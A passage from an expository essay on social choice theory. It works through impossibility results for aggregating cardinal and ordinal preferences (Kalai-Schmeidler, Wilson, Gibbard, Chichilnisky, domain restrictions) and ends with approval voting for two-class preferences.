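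A rule for two people shows how much freedom that is. It rescales both people's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and gives person 2 a weight of half the smallest gap between any two of person 1's utilities. Society's utility for each alternative is person 1's utility plus person 2's weighted utility.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1, in both cases | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Person 2, first case | 0 | 1 | 0 |
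| Society, first case | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Person 2, second case | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Society, second case | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

Person 1's smallest gap is 0.5, so person 2 has a weight of 0.25. This is too small to reverse any of person 1's strict preferences, so her ranking is always society's, which makes her an *ordinal dictator*. But person 2 still affects society's choices between lotteries. Suppose society chooses between y for certain and a lottery that yields x with a probability of 60 per cent and z otherwise. In the first case, society's expected utility is 0.6 from the lottery and 0.75 from y, so it chooses y. In the second case, its expected utility is 0.75 from the lottery and 0.5 from y, so it chooses the lottery. Person 1 prefers the lottery in both cases, so she is not a *cardinal dictator*, whose preference intensities would also be society's.

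This rule violates set independence once a fourth alternative, w, is added. If person 1 gives w a utility of 0.9, her smallest gap shrinks to 0.1 and person 2's weight shrinks to 0.05. In the first case, society's utility for y falls from 0.75 to 0.55, while its utilities for x and z stay at 1 and 0. Society's intensities over {x, y, z} therefore change even though nobody's preferences over those three do.

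### From an ordinal dictator to a cardinal one

With at least four alternatives, the ordinal dictator must also be a cardinal dictator. The proof below is one of several possible, and it shows what continuity contributes.

Let person 1 be the ordinal dictator, and suppose she ranks x above y above z. Society then has the same ranking. We scale society's utilities so that x has utility 1 and z has utility 0, and call society's resulting utility for y the *social position* of y. We define person 1's position for y in the same way, using her own utilities. We need to show that the two positions are always equal.

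Nobody but person 1 can influence the social position of an alternative. Suppose person 1 puts y at 0.5, and a change in other people's utilities for y moves its social position from 0.6 to 0.7. Suppose also that other people's utilities for a fourth alternative, w, stay fixed. By set independence, the social position of w depends only on preferences over {x, z, w}, so the change in utilities for y cannot affect it. If person 1 puts w just above 0.5, she prefers w to y, and so does society both before and after the change, so the social position of w must be above 0.7. If she puts w just below 0.5, its social position must be below 0.6. The social position of w must therefore jump by at least 0.1 as her utility for w passes through 0.5, which would violate continuity. The same reasoning covers changes in other people's utilities for x or z, with the remaining two alternatives as the fixed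 points of the scale.

The social position of y is therefore a function f of person 1's position. The squeeze between "just above" and "just below" also shows that f is the same whichever alternatives are at the top, in the middle and at the bottom, because w can replace any of them.

Suppose person 1 puts w a fraction s of the way from z to x, and y a fraction t of the way from z to w. Then y is a fraction st of the way from z to x. Society's fractions must multiply in the same way, so f(st) = f(s)f(t). The only increasing functions with this property for fractions between 0 and 1 are powers of t, such as t² or the square root of t.

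The multiplication rule also applies to distances measured down from the top, and only one of these powers satisfies it in both directions. Suppose f(t) = t². If person 1 puts an alternative halfway between z and x, society puts it at 0.25, which is 0.75 of the way down from x. A quarter is half of a half, so if she puts an alternative a quarter of the way down, society should put it 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 of the way down. But she has put it at 0.75, so society puts it at 0.75² = 0.5625, which is only 0.4375 of the way down. Every power except the first fails in this way, so f(t) = t and society's intensities are person 1's.

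The last step is to show that society is indifferent between two alternatives whenever the dictator, person 1, is. Arrow's definition lets other people decide in that case, but here they can't. If person 1 is indifferent between x and y and prefers both to z, we can set her utility for w slightly above or slightly below her utility for x and y. Society must rank w as she does in both cases, so its utilities for x and y must be equal. A similar argument applies if she prefers z to both. Since pairwise independence holds, society must also be indifferent between x and y when she is indifferent among all the alternatives.

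If we replace weak Pareto with strong Pareto, no rule satisfies all the conditions when there are two or more people. When person 1 is indifferent between x and y, somebody else prefers x and nobody prefers y, strong Pareto requires society to prefer x, but a cardinal dictatorship by person 1 requires society to be indifferent. In Arrow's setting, a second person could settle the first one's ties and a third could settle the second's, but a single social utility function that satisfies set independence can't represent such an order of priority.

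One might object that set independence restricts society's intensities too much. Mongin anticipated a similar objection to a strong cardinal independence axiom that he and Coulhon had used in 1989, that it places a demanding informational requirement on the social observer. The objection has some force against the conclusion that there is a cardinal dictator, which depends on this restriction. It doesn't affect the conclusion that there is an ordinal dictator, because the overlapping-sets argument restricts only society's ranking.

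### Does the theorem need continuity?

In the abstract of their 1977 paper, Kalai and Schmeidler report that Samuelson's conjecture is true given an additional axiom of continuity and "not true when continuity is not required". Brandl and Brandt, however, credit Hylland (1980), who published a comment under the same title, with pointing out that the theorem does not need the continuity assumption. These claims contradict each other if they refer to the same set of conditions.

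Hylland's verdict is correct under the conditions set out above. The proof used continuity to rule out a jump, but we can use counting instead. Suppose again that person 1 puts y at 0.5 and that other people can move its social position from 0.6 to 0.7. We now measure y on a scale from z to w instead of from z to x. If person 1 puts w at 0.8 on the old scale, y is at 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 on the new one. The social position of y on the new scale is its old social position divided by that of w. Since the social position of w does not depend on anyone's utility for y, other people can still move the social position of y.

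We can replace 0.5 with any number between 0 and 1 by changing where person 1 puts w, though for numbers below 0.5 she must prefer w to x. If other people have influence at one number, they have it at every number, and each case requires a jump in the social position of x, the alternative that is now free to move. But a quantity that only rises and stays between 0 and 1 can make at most ten jumps of a tenth or more, at most a hundred of a hundredth or more, and so on. It therefore has only countably many jumps, too few to supply one for each of the uncountably many numbers between 0 and 1. So other people have no influence even if the rule is allowed to be discontinuous. The same argument shows that f has no jumps.

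A counterexample must therefore relax one of the conditions, and one way is to make an exception for complete indifference. For example, a rule could copy person 1's cardinal preference unless she is indifferent among all the alternatives, in which case it copies person 2's. This rule violates set independence. If person 1 is indifferent among x, y and z but prefers w, society is indifferent among the first three. If she then becomes indifferent to w as well, society adopts person 2's preference over x, y and z, although person 1's preference over those three has not changed. But if we waive set independence for any set over which somebody is completely indifferent, the rule satisfies it, and person 1 is not a cardinal dictator in the full sense. We would need continuity to exclude the rule, because society follows person 1 as her utility differences shrink towards zero, then switches abruptly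 to person 2 when they vanish.

Even this use of continuity depends on which preferences count as close to each other. In *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities and Cardinal Preferences*, Chichilnisky (1983) proves an impossibility theorem that replaces independence with continuity and equal treatment. She rescales every preference to run from 0 to 1 and treats total indifference as an isolated point. Shrinking all of person 1's utility differences in proportion then leaves person 1's preference unchanged, so it never approaches indifference and the rule counts as continuous. Kalai and Schmeidler probably did not have this rule in mind, because Chichilnisky equates their space of cardinal utilities with one that excludes total indifference.

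## Can a rule avoid a dictator by declaring ties?

The easiest way to avoid a dictator is to declare all alternatives tied at every profile. This *null rule* always gives the same ranking, so it satisfies every independence condition discussed so far and is unaffected by rescaling people's utilities. It treats all people and all alternatives alike, and it satisfies Pareto indifference. In terms of weighted sums of utilities, it gives everyone a weight of zero. But it never ranks one alternative above another, so it violates weak Pareto, which requires society to prefer x to y when everyone does.

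A useful rule would have to lie between the null rule and a dictatorship. Robert Wilson proved in 1972 that almost no such rules exist if society's ranking must be complete and transitive.

### Wilson's theorem

Wilson replaced the Pareto principle with a much weaker requirement called *weak non-imposition*. For any alternatives x and y, society must rank x at least as high as y at one or more profiles. This excludes a rule that ranks x above y above z whatever people want, perhaps out of tradition.

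With at least three alternatives and a finite group of people, any social welfare function that satisfies social ordering, unrestricted domain, pairwise independence and weak non-imposition is the null rule, has a dictator, or has a *reversed dictator*. A person is a reversed dictator if society strictly prefers y to x whenever she strictly prefers x to y.

The proof starts from unanimity. If everyone strictly prefers x to y, pairwise independence fixes society's verdict on that pair. There are three possibilities.

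- Suppose society prefers x. By weak non-imposition, some pattern of individual preferences between y and a third alternative z leads society to rank y at least as high as z. Give people those preferences and put x at the top of everyone's ranking. Society prefers x to y and ranks y at least as high as z, so it prefers x to z, as everyone does. Similar steps extend this to every pair, so the rule satisfies weak Pareto, and by Arrow's theorem it has a dictator.
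- Suppose society prefers y. The same steps show that it goes against every unanimous strict preference. If we turn all its rankings upside down, we get a rule that satisfies weak Pareto and so has a dictator, who is a reversed dictator under the original rule.
- Suppose society is indifferent, and that this is its response to unanimity on every pair. Take any profile and move z to the top of everyone's ranking, which doesn't affect how people rank x and y. Society is now indifferent between z and x and between z and y, so it is indifferent between x and y. The rule is therefore null.

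Lauwers (1999) reports in *Topological social choice* a result by Malawski and Zhou that independence and non-imposition together imply the Pareto condition. This is too strong as worded, because a rule that reverses one person's ranking satisfies both conditions and violates Pareto. The conclusion should be that a non-null rule satisfies either weak Pareto or its exact reverse.

The different Pareto conditions exclude different rules on Wilson's list.

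| Rule | Pareto indifference | Weak Pareto | Strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null rule | Satisfies | Violates | Violates |
| Reverse one person's ranking | Satisfies | Violates | Violates |
| Copy one person's ranking, ties included | Satisfies | Satisfies | Violates |
| Copy one person's ranking and let others break her ties in a fixed order | Satisfies | Satisfies | Satisfies |

Pareto indifference does not exclude dictators, reversed dictators or the null rule, and no Pareto condition excludes every dictator. Equal treatment of people rules out dictators and reversed dictators but not the null rule. Bengt Hansson proved in 1969 that only the null rule remains if we require independence and equal treatment of both people and alternatives.

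Taking preference intensities into account adds no rules to the list. Bordes and colleagues prove Wilson's theorem for social welfare functionals that satisfy independence for utilities and invariance to separate rescaling. Their version also covers economic settings, such as the allocation of goods, where people's possible preferences are restricted. It still requires the admissible preferences to be varied enough, and it requires weak non-imposition only for sets of alternatives to which people may attach any utilities.

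On some of these restricted domains, weak Pareto also excludes rules that are neither null nor fully dictatorial. Suppose the alternatives are bundles of public goods, and everyone always wants more of every good. Everyone then prefers any other bundle to the empty one. A rule could follow one person's preferences among all the other bundles but rank the empty bundle above them. This rule violates weak Pareto, but it satisfies independence, isn't null, and has no dictator in the full sense, because it overrides that person's preference for the other bundles over the empty one.

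### Tying only some alternatives

The last step of Wilson's proof requires ties to be transitive. If society can be indifferent between x and y and between y and z but prefer x to z, less extreme rules become possible.

There is a reasonable case for allowing this. In the second edition of his book, Arrow defended transitivity by arguing that a collective choice should not depend on the path society takes to reach it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Charles Plott showed in 1973 that this path independence doesn't require full transitivity. It is enough that the social preference is complete and that strict preferences are transitive. Amartya Sen had shown in 1969 that a rule can meet this weaker requirement and all of Arrow's other conditions.

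The standard example is the *Pareto extension rule*. Society strictly prefers x to y if at least one person does and nobody prefers y to x, and x and y tie in every other case. The rule satisfies strong Pareto and pairwise independence, treats everyone equally and has no dictator. Its strict preferences are transitive because, if nobody objects to ranking x above y or y above z, nobody objects to ranking x above z.

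The price is a very large number of ties. Suppose five people have these rankings:

| Person | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | y | z | w |
| 2 | x | y | z | w |
| 3 | x | z | y | w |
| 4 | x | y | w | z |
| 5 | y | x | z | w |

Persons 3, 4 and 5 each differ from persons 1 and 2 only in swapping two neighbouring alternatives. Under the rule, society prefers x to z, x to w and y to w, but it is indifferent between x and y, between y and z, and between z and w, even though four of the five people agree about each of these tied pairs. The ties aren't transitive, since society is indifferent between x and y and between y and z but prefers x to z.

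The rule decides even fewer pairs when the group is less like-minded. If each of five people is equally likely to prefer either of two alternatives, independently of the others, all five agree with probability 2/32, so the rule ties fifteen pairs out of sixteen on average. With twenty people, it decides about one pair in half a million.

In the kindergarten example, the Pareto extension rule ties x and y in both the mild and the severe profile. Adding lotteries as alternatives helps a little, because people who disagree about every sure outcome may still agree about some lotteries. But the rule can't use intensities to settle any pair on which people disagree.

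### Oligarchies

Other rules with transitive strict preferences decide more than the Pareto extension rule, but only by giving some people more power than others. Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that every rule of this kind has an *oligarchy*. With at least three alternatives and a finite group of people, suppose that a rule satisfies unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and pairwise independence, and that its social preferences are complete with a transitive strict part. Then there is a group of people, the oligarchs, such that

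- society strictly prefers x to y whenever all the oligarchs do, and
- society never strictly prefers x to y if any oligarch strictly prefers y.

Gibbard called this a liberum veto oligarchy, after the old Polish parliament, where a single deputy could block a law. A dictatorship is the special case in which the oligarchy has one member.

The proof uses decisive groups, as Arrow's does. Suppose G and H are both decisive for every pair. Let people who belong to both groups have the ranking xyz, the other members of G zxy, the other members of H yzx, and everyone else zyx. Society prefers x to y because all of G does, and y to z because all of H does, so it prefers x to z. Only the people in both groups prefer x to z. There must be at least one such person, or society would prefer x to z against everyone's wishes. We can extend their decisiveness from this pair to all the others as before,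 since that argument used only strict preferences, so the people in both groups are decisive on their own. If we keep taking overlaps, we end with a smallest decisive group, whose members, the oligarchs, belong to every other decisive group.

Each oligarch has a veto. Suppose, to the contrary, that society preferred x to y although one oligarch preferred y to x. Now suppose she ranks y first, z second and x third, while everyone else puts z on top without changing their preferences between x and y. Everyone prefers z to x, so society does too, and since it still prefers x to y, it must prefer z to y. But she prefers y to z and everyone else prefers z to y, so the others would be decisive without her. This is impossible because she belongs to every decisive group.

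Arrow's proof would next split the oligarchy in two. That step infers a strict preference from a tie and another strict preference, but here this inference need not hold for society's preferences.

Gibbard's theorem also holds for rules that take utilities as inputs. The rescaling step in Sen's proof and the argument from overlapping sets both compare the social preference over a single pair of alternatives at different profiles. Neither assumes that social preferences are transitive, so the conditions in those arguments still imply pairwise independence.

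If we require equal treatment, everyone must be an oligarch, and society never prefers x to y when anybody prefers y to x. A smaller oligarchy decides more pairs but consults fewer people. If each oligarch is equally likely to prefer either option in a pair, independently of the others, an oligarchy of two agrees on half the pairs on average, one of three on a quarter, and one of five on a sixteenth. People outside the oligarchy can at most influence pairs on which at least one oligarch is indifferent and no two oligarchs have opposite preferences.

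When people are deeply divided, it may be more accurate to leave x and y unranked than to declare a tie, which treats them as equally good. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, allows this: society's preferences must be transitive but need not be complete. He again finds a group whose unanimous strict preferences society must follow, and society leaves a pair unranked whenever two members of the group have opposite strict preferences. Leaving these pairs unranked instead of tied restores transitivity, but it doesn't help a society that has to choose between them.

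### Ties and sudden jumps

A rule that need not satisfy independence can use intensities and declare ties only at exact deadlocks, as the stretching rule does. But near a deadlock, a tiny change in one person's preferences can reverse the social preference. Chichilnisky shows that with finitely many alternatives, every rule that treats people equally and respects complete agreement has some such jump.

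Total indifference is an isolated point in her space of preferences because she rescales every other preference to run from 0 to 1. Total indifference can't be rescaled this way because all its utilities are equal, so with three alternatives it becomes 0, 0 and 0. Every other preference gives at least one alternative a utility of 1, which is a full unit away from total indifference, so no sequence of other preferences can converge to it.

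With three alternatives, the remaining preferences form a closed loop. The loop starts with utilities of 1, 0 and 0 for x, y and z. Then y rises to 1, x falls to 0, z rises to 1, y falls to 0, x rises to 1 and z falls to 0. This returns us to the start after passing through every cardinal preference except total indifference. With four alternatives, the preferences form a surface with the same shape as a hollow sphere, and with more they form its counterpart in higher dimensions.

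Chichilnisky places three conditions on a rule that turns a profile of cardinal preferences into a social cardinal preference.

- *Continuity*: the social preference never jumps, as in Kalai and Schmeidler's theorem.
- *Anonymity*: the social preference stays the same if people exchange preferences with each other.
- *Respect for unanimity*: if everyone has exactly the same cardinal preference, society has it too.

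She describes respect for unanimity as weaker than the Pareto condition. That is correct if the Pareto condition also covers lotteries and indifference, but a Pareto condition limited to sure outcomes wouldn't determine society's preference intensities. Respect for unanimity doesn't apply once two people's preferences differ in any way, even if everyone prefers x to y.

No rule satisfies all three conditions when there are at least two people and a finite set of at least three alternatives. For two people and three alternatives, we can prove this by counting trips around the loop.

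Society can't use total indifference as a compromise when neither person is totally indifferent. We can change any such profile gradually into any other, and a continuous rule can't jump to or from total indifference, because it is an isolated point. If society were totally indifferent at one of these profiles, it would be so at all of them, including those where both people have the same preference.

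Suppose person 1's preference travels once around the loop while person 2's stays fixed. The social preference ends where it began, so it has gone around some whole number of times, k, which may be zero or negative. By anonymity, it also goes around k times if person 2's preference travels while person 1's stays fixed. If the two preferences travel one after the other, the total is 2k. If they travel together, they agree throughout, so the social preference must go around exactly once.

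We can gradually change the joint trip into the two separate trips by letting person 2 lag further behind. A whole number can't change gradually, so 2k must equal 1, which is impossible when k is a whole number. The same is true with m people, where the equation is mk = 1.

The stretching rule jumps in a case where person 1 has utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 for x, y and z, and person 2 has 0 for x and 1 for z.

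| Person 2's utility for y | Totals for x, y, z | Social preference, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 1, 1.02, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0.50 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.48 | 1, 0.98, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |

A small change in one person's utility for y moves y from the top of the social ranking to the bottom.

Anonymity requires much more than the absence of a dictator, so the theorem does not show that a continuous rule must have one. Lauwers gives a continuous rule for two people whose preferences lie on a circle. It weights person 2 more heavily when the two nearly agree and follows person 1 when they are directly opposed. The rule respects unanimity, and neither person always prevails. Since the loop has the same shape as a circle, the idea also applies to cardinal preferences over three alternatives.

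### Infinitely many alternatives

Chichilnisky also proves that rules satisfying her three conditions exist when there are infinitely many separate alternatives. Whether such rules exist depends on whether the space of preferences is *contractible*, meaning that we can shrink it gradually to a point without leaving it. A loop isn't contractible. The surface we get with four alternatives isn't either, because it encloses a hollow, even though we can shrink any loop on it to a point. Each extra alternative fills the previous hollow and creates one in a higher dimension, and with infinitely many alternatives no hollow remains. We can then match preferences continuously with points in a space where averaging is always possible, average those points, and translate the result back into a preference.

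Chichilnisky warns that these rules are not robust. Each is the limit of rules for larger and larger finite sets of alternatives, and her first theorem shows that those finite-set rules can't be continuous and anonymous while also respecting unanimity. The possibility result therefore offers little to a society that compares finitely many alternatives. She notes that Kalai and Schmeidler's impossibility result still holds with infinitely many alternatives, because independence reduces the infinite case to finite sets.

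### Is continuity at total indifference too much to ask?

Lauwers explains that continuity is attractive because nobody can measure preferences exactly, so a collective choice shouldn't be too sensitive to small errors. This argument applies to utilities that we infer from choices between lotteries. But whether a change counts as small depends on which preferences we regard as close, and critics attack the theorem on this point.

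In the example above, the totals move smoothly from 1.02 to 1 to 0.98, and the jump appears only when we rescale them. Huang (2009), in *Is a continuous rational social aggregation impossible on continuum spaces?*, makes this point about an earlier theorem by Chichilnisky on rankings of a continuous range of alternatives. In Huang's example, the utility functions x/n approach zero everywhere as n grows, but they all represent the same ranking, so the rankings never approach indifference. Huang proves that a continuous and anonymous rule can satisfy strong Pareto if it outputs a social utility function and we keep that function's scale.

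Another way to avoid a dictator is to let near-ties converge to ties. *Existence Theorems of Continuous Social Aggregation for Infinite Discrete Alternatives* (Chen and Huang, 2017) defines social preferences as converging to a limit if every strict preference in the limit eventually appears in them. Under this definition, continuous and anonymous rules that respect unanimity exist for an infinite list of alternatives. But a social preference that forever switches between x over y and y over x then counts as converging to a tie between them. Total indifference contains no strict preferences, so every sequence converges to it, and continuity places no restriction on a rule where it declares all alternatives tied.

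Greenfield and Zhang (2018), in *Null preference and the resolution of the topological social choice paradox*, also add total indifference as a social outcome, using a notion of closeness that makes the space contractible. They prove that society needs this outcome only at profiles that represent a tie, and that these profiles have measure zero when individual preferences form a sphere, as cardinal preferences over finitely many alternatives do. So ties can be extremely rare once we give up independence. Le Breton and Uriarte considered and rejected this notion of closeness in 1990.

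Admitting total indifference can also make the conditions too easy to satisfy. *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (Fang, 2026) studies rankings of finitely many alternatives and replaces continuity with a condition called face-monotonicity. Under this condition, if people turn some of their strict preferences into ties, society may do the same but may not add or reverse a strict preference. Fang proves that an anonymous rule that respects unanimity can meet this condition only if every connected part of the space of preferences is contractible. The paper leaves out total indifference because including it would make every such space contractible, so the test would exclude nothing.

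With total indifference included, one rule that passes is to merge neighbouring levels of people's rankings only as much as needed to make all the rankings the same. For the five people above, this rule ties all four alternatives, even though everyone prefers x to z.

Whether the stretching rule's jump matters depends on what its totals mean. If they measure how much is at stake, society reverses its ranking only where the difference between the alternatives is tiny, and continuity there is too much to demand. But the totals measure this only if one person's range from worst to best is worth as much as another's. Someone who rejects comparisons between people can't call a gap of 0.02 small, so they can't use this defence.

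## How varied must the allowed preferences be for the impossibility to hold?

Arrow requires a rule to handle every profile, including many that may never occur, and the proofs rely on this. To show that a decisive group contains a smaller one, we gave people the rankings xyz, zxy and yzx. To derive pairwise independence from independence for triples, we gave the fifth child a utility of 9,800 for a fourth alternative. If nobody could have such preferences, these steps would fail, and a rule might satisfy the other conditions without a dictator.

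Some restrictions on preferences are realistic. People comparing public budgets usually want more of every good, and voters on a left–right scale tend to like a party less the further it is from their own position. But most such restrictions leave preferences varied enough for the impossibility to hold. The proofs require only that people can rank some triples of alternatives freely, and that these triples overlap enough to extend one person's power from each triple to the next.

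### Linking free triples

A *free triple* is a set of three alternatives that everyone may rank in any of the 13 possible ways. Under pairwise independence, society's ranking of the three depends only on how people rank them, so Arrow's theorem applies to the triple on its own and gives it a local dictator. In 1979, Ehud Kalai, Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite gave conditions under which all the local dictators must be the same person. The argument about lotteries in a triangle used their method.

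A pair of alternatives is *trivial* if somebody can rank it in only one way. Two pairs are *connected* if a chain of free triples leads from one to the other, with each triple sharing two alternatives with the next. A domain is *saturating* if it has at least two non-trivial pairs and all its non-trivial pairs are connected. Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite proved that if everyone has the same set of allowed preferences and the domain is saturating, any social welfare function that satisfies weak Pareto and pairwise independence has a dictator.

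To prove this, take two non-trivial pairs, {x, y} and {u, v}, connected by, say, the free triples xya, yab, abu and buv. The first two triples share y and a, so they have the same dictator, as with the lotteries. This also holds for each later pair of neighbours in the chain, so the same person dictates over every non-trivial pair. On a trivial pair, everyone has the same preference because everyone has the same set of allowed preferences. If that preference is strict, weak Pareto makes society share it.

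Without the overlaps, different people can control different parts of the social ranking. Suppose there are three prizes and three penalties, and everyone prefers every prize to every penalty. People may rank the prizes in any order, and likewise the penalties. A rule can then rank the prizes as person 1 does, rank the penalties as person 2 does, and place every prize above every penalty. This rule satisfies weak Pareto and pairwise independence and has no dictator.

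The impossibility also depends on everyone having the same allowed preferences. In an example from Le Breton and Weymark, two people may rank x, y and z freely, but person 1 always ranks w first and person 2 always ranks it last. Society can copy person 1's ranking of x, y and z and put w last. Person 1 is then not a dictator, because person 2 always prevails on w. However, Le Breton and Weymark prove that on any saturating domain one person still dictates over all the non-trivial pairs.

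Saturation is sufficient for the impossibility but not necessary. Suppose everyone is either indifferent between a and d, or ranks a above b and b above d, while a fourth alternative, c, may be ranked anywhere. The triples abc and bcd are free and share two alternatives, so they have the same dictator. No free triple contains both a and d, because nobody can prefer d to a. But whenever the dictator prefers a to d, she also prefers a to b and b to d. Society must follow her on both pairs, so by transitivity it prefers a to d.

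### Economic and political preferences

Le Breton and Weymark go through many domains from economics and political science. These are some of the cases in which everyone has the same set of allowed preferences:

| Alternatives | Allowed preferences | Saturating? |
|---|---|---|
| Points on a line or in a space | Any continuous preference | Yes |
| Bundles of two or more public goods | Continuous, more is better, mixtures are at least as good as the worse bundle | Yes |
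| Lotteries over three or more prizes | Any vNM preference | Yes |
| Policies with two or more dimensions | The closer to the person's ideal policy, the better | Yes |
| Policies on a line | Single-peaked | No |

The public-goods case shows that a domain can be saturating even when many triples are not free. Let (4, 1) stand for four parks and one library. A pair such as (4, 1) and (3, 1) is trivial because everyone wants more parks. People can rank (4, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 4) in any order, but if (3, 3) replaces (2, 2), the triple is no longer free because nobody can rank (3, 3) last. The average of (4, 1) and (1, 4) is (2.5, 2.5), which is at least as good as the worse of the two, and (3, 3) is better still. But chains of free triples still connect all the non-trivial pairs.

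Knowing some of people's preferences in advance may not avoid the impossibility either. Le Breton and Weymark report a 1991 theorem by Redekop about bundles of two or more public goods. Suppose we know that everyone would give the same answers to a finite list of questions of the form "do you prefer this bundle to that one?". If people may have any continuous preference for more goods that fits those answers, the impossibility still holds, however long the list.

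Le Breton and Weymark conclude that economic restrictions provide no satisfactory way to avoid the impossibility for social welfare functions, except when the alternatives lie on a line and preferences are single-peaked. They report more mixed results for rules that choose from certain feasible sets without having to rank all the alternatives.

Their survey contains a case very similar to the exception. Suppose there are only two public goods, and each person considers a park worth a fixed number of libraries. Society can then adopt the preferences of the person with the median number. If three people think a park is worth 0.5, 1 and 3 libraries, society values a park at one library and prefers three libraries to two parks, as the first two people do. With an odd number of people, this rule always agrees with the majority. It works because people's preferences differ in only one number. With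 three goods, the domain is saturating again.

### Single-peaked preferences

A person's preferences are *single-peaked* if she has a favourite point on a line and likes alternatives less the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting produces a social ordering if everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the same line and the number of people is odd. The median of people's favourite points ranks first.

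If x, y and z lie on the line in that order, everyone must prefer y to at least one of the other two. Only seven of the 13 possible rankings meet this condition, so no triple is free. One of the excluded rankings is zxy, which the Condorcet cycle needs.

With an even number of people, majority voting can produce ties that are not transitive. Le Breton and Weymark describe a remedy, based on work by Hervé Moulin, that adds fixed preferences as if they belonged to phantom voters. If there are n people, we add n − 1 phantoms, so the total is odd and the phantoms cannot outvote a unanimous group. For example, if two people's favourite tax rates are 10 and 30 per cent and the single phantom's is 20 per cent, the median of 20 per cent wins. The rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain, and it treats people equally.

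With single-peaked preferences we can avoid a dictator, but a rule that satisfies independence for utilities and invariance to separate rescaling still can't use intensities. The kindergarten preferences are single-peaked if we place y between x and z, since the children's rankings are xyz and yxz. Majority voting puts x above y in both the mild and the severe profile, and any other rule that satisfies the two conditions must also rank x and y the same way in both. The part of Sen's proof that shows this only requires that rescaling a person's utilities always gives another allowed utility function, and rescaled single-peaked utilities are still single-peaked.

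### Four richness conditions

Brandl and Brandt measure variety differently. They call a domain of preferences over lotteries *rich* if it meets four conditions:

- *Neutrality between alternatives*: if people may have a certain preference, they may also have any preference that we get by exchanging the places of alternatives in it.
- *Total indifference*: people may be indifferent among all the alternatives.
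- *Reversal*: if people may have a certain preference, they may also have its exact opposite, for lotteries as well as sure outcomes.
- *A worse alternative*: for any allowed preference and any set of up to four alternatives, some allowed preference ranks those alternatives in the same way and puts a further one below them all.

These conditions make every three sure outcomes a free triple. Applied to total indifference, the last condition gives a preference that ties x and y above z. Reversing it puts z above the tied x and y. If we instead keep only x above z and add a worse alternative, we get a strict ranking of three. Swapping the alternatives then produces all 13 rankings. Arrow's theorem therefore applies to any rich domain if society's preferences must be transitive, although Brandl and Brandt designed the conditions for a theorem that also covers cyclic preferences.

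The domain of all vNM preferences is rich, and so is the domain of weighted linear utility, a generalisation of expected utility that keeps transitivity but drops the vNM independence axiom. The next table compares vNM preferences with two narrower domains, assuming a finite number of alternatives that is at least five.

| Domain | Neutrality | Total indifference | Reversal | A worse alternative |
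|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vNM preferences | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Single-peaked on a fixed line | No | No | No | No |
| Two classes, good and bad | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Single-peaked preferences fail every condition. Exchanging alternatives' places can put a middle alternative last, total indifference has no peak, and reversal turns a peak into a trough. The last condition fails for the two ends of the line because any alternative between them must be better than at least one end. Two-class preferences fail only the last condition, since someone who considers x good and y bad can't consider anything worse than y.

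### Why two classes work

A person has *two-class preferences* if she divides the alternatives into good and bad and is indifferent within each class, or if she is indifferent among all the alternatives. We can assign each person a utility of 1 for every alternative she considers good and 0 for every one she considers bad, then rank the alternatives by total utility. An alternative's total is the number of people who consider it good, so this rule is *approval voting*.

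Adding utilities that run from 0 to 1 usually violates independence. In Brandl and Brandt's example, person 1's utility for y changes while person 2's utilities stay the same.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1, before | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 1, after | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Person 2, before and after | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total, before | 1.33 | 1 | 0 |
| Total, after | 1.33 | 1.5 | 0 |

In both cases, person 1 prefers x to y and person 2 prefers y to x, but society's preference switches from x to y. This happens because person 1's utility difference between x and y depends on how both compare with z.

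With two classes, a person's preference between x and y fixes that difference. If she prefers x to y, then x must be good and y bad, so the difference is 1. If she prefers y, it is −1. If she is indifferent, it is 0, whether she considers both good or both bad. In the next example, all four people change their minds about z, and person 4 also moves x and y from good to bad.

| | x, before | y, before | z, before | x, after | y, after | z, after |
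|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Person 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Although z has moved from last place to first, nobody's preference between x and y has changed, and x is still one point ahead of y. The same holds for larger sets and their lotteries, because people's preferences over a set determine all the differences between its alternatives' totals. Approval voting therefore satisfies set independence.

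It also agrees with majority voting. People who are indifferent between x and y add the same amount to both totals, so x has the higher total exactly when more people prefer x to y than prefer y to x. Majority voting can't produce a cycle here because it ranks the alternatives by their totals.

Inada (1964), in *A Note on the Simple Majority Decision Rule*, extended Arrow's conditions for consistent majority voting to cover two-class preferences, among other cases. Inada (1969), in *The Simple Majority Decision Rule*, catalogued every list of rankings for which majority voting is consistent whichever ranking each person picks from the list.

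### Approval voting is the only such rule

Maniquet and Mongin (2014), in *Approval voting and Arrow's impossibility theorem*, prove that with at least three alternatives, approval voting is the only social welfare function for two-class preferences that treats people equally and satisfies pairwise independence, Pareto indifference and weak Pareto.

Independence and Pareto indifference together imply that the rule treats all pairs alike. Suppose people's preferences between x and y match their preferences between z and w. We can then make everyone indifferent between x and z, and between y and w. Society must also be indifferent between x and z, and between y and w, so it must rank x against y in the same way as z against w.

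Suppose that as many people prefer x to y as prefer y to x. If the two groups swap preferences, society's ranking of x and y must stay the same because the rule treats people equally. But the ranking must also reverse because the rule treats pairs alike. Both can hold only if x and y tie.

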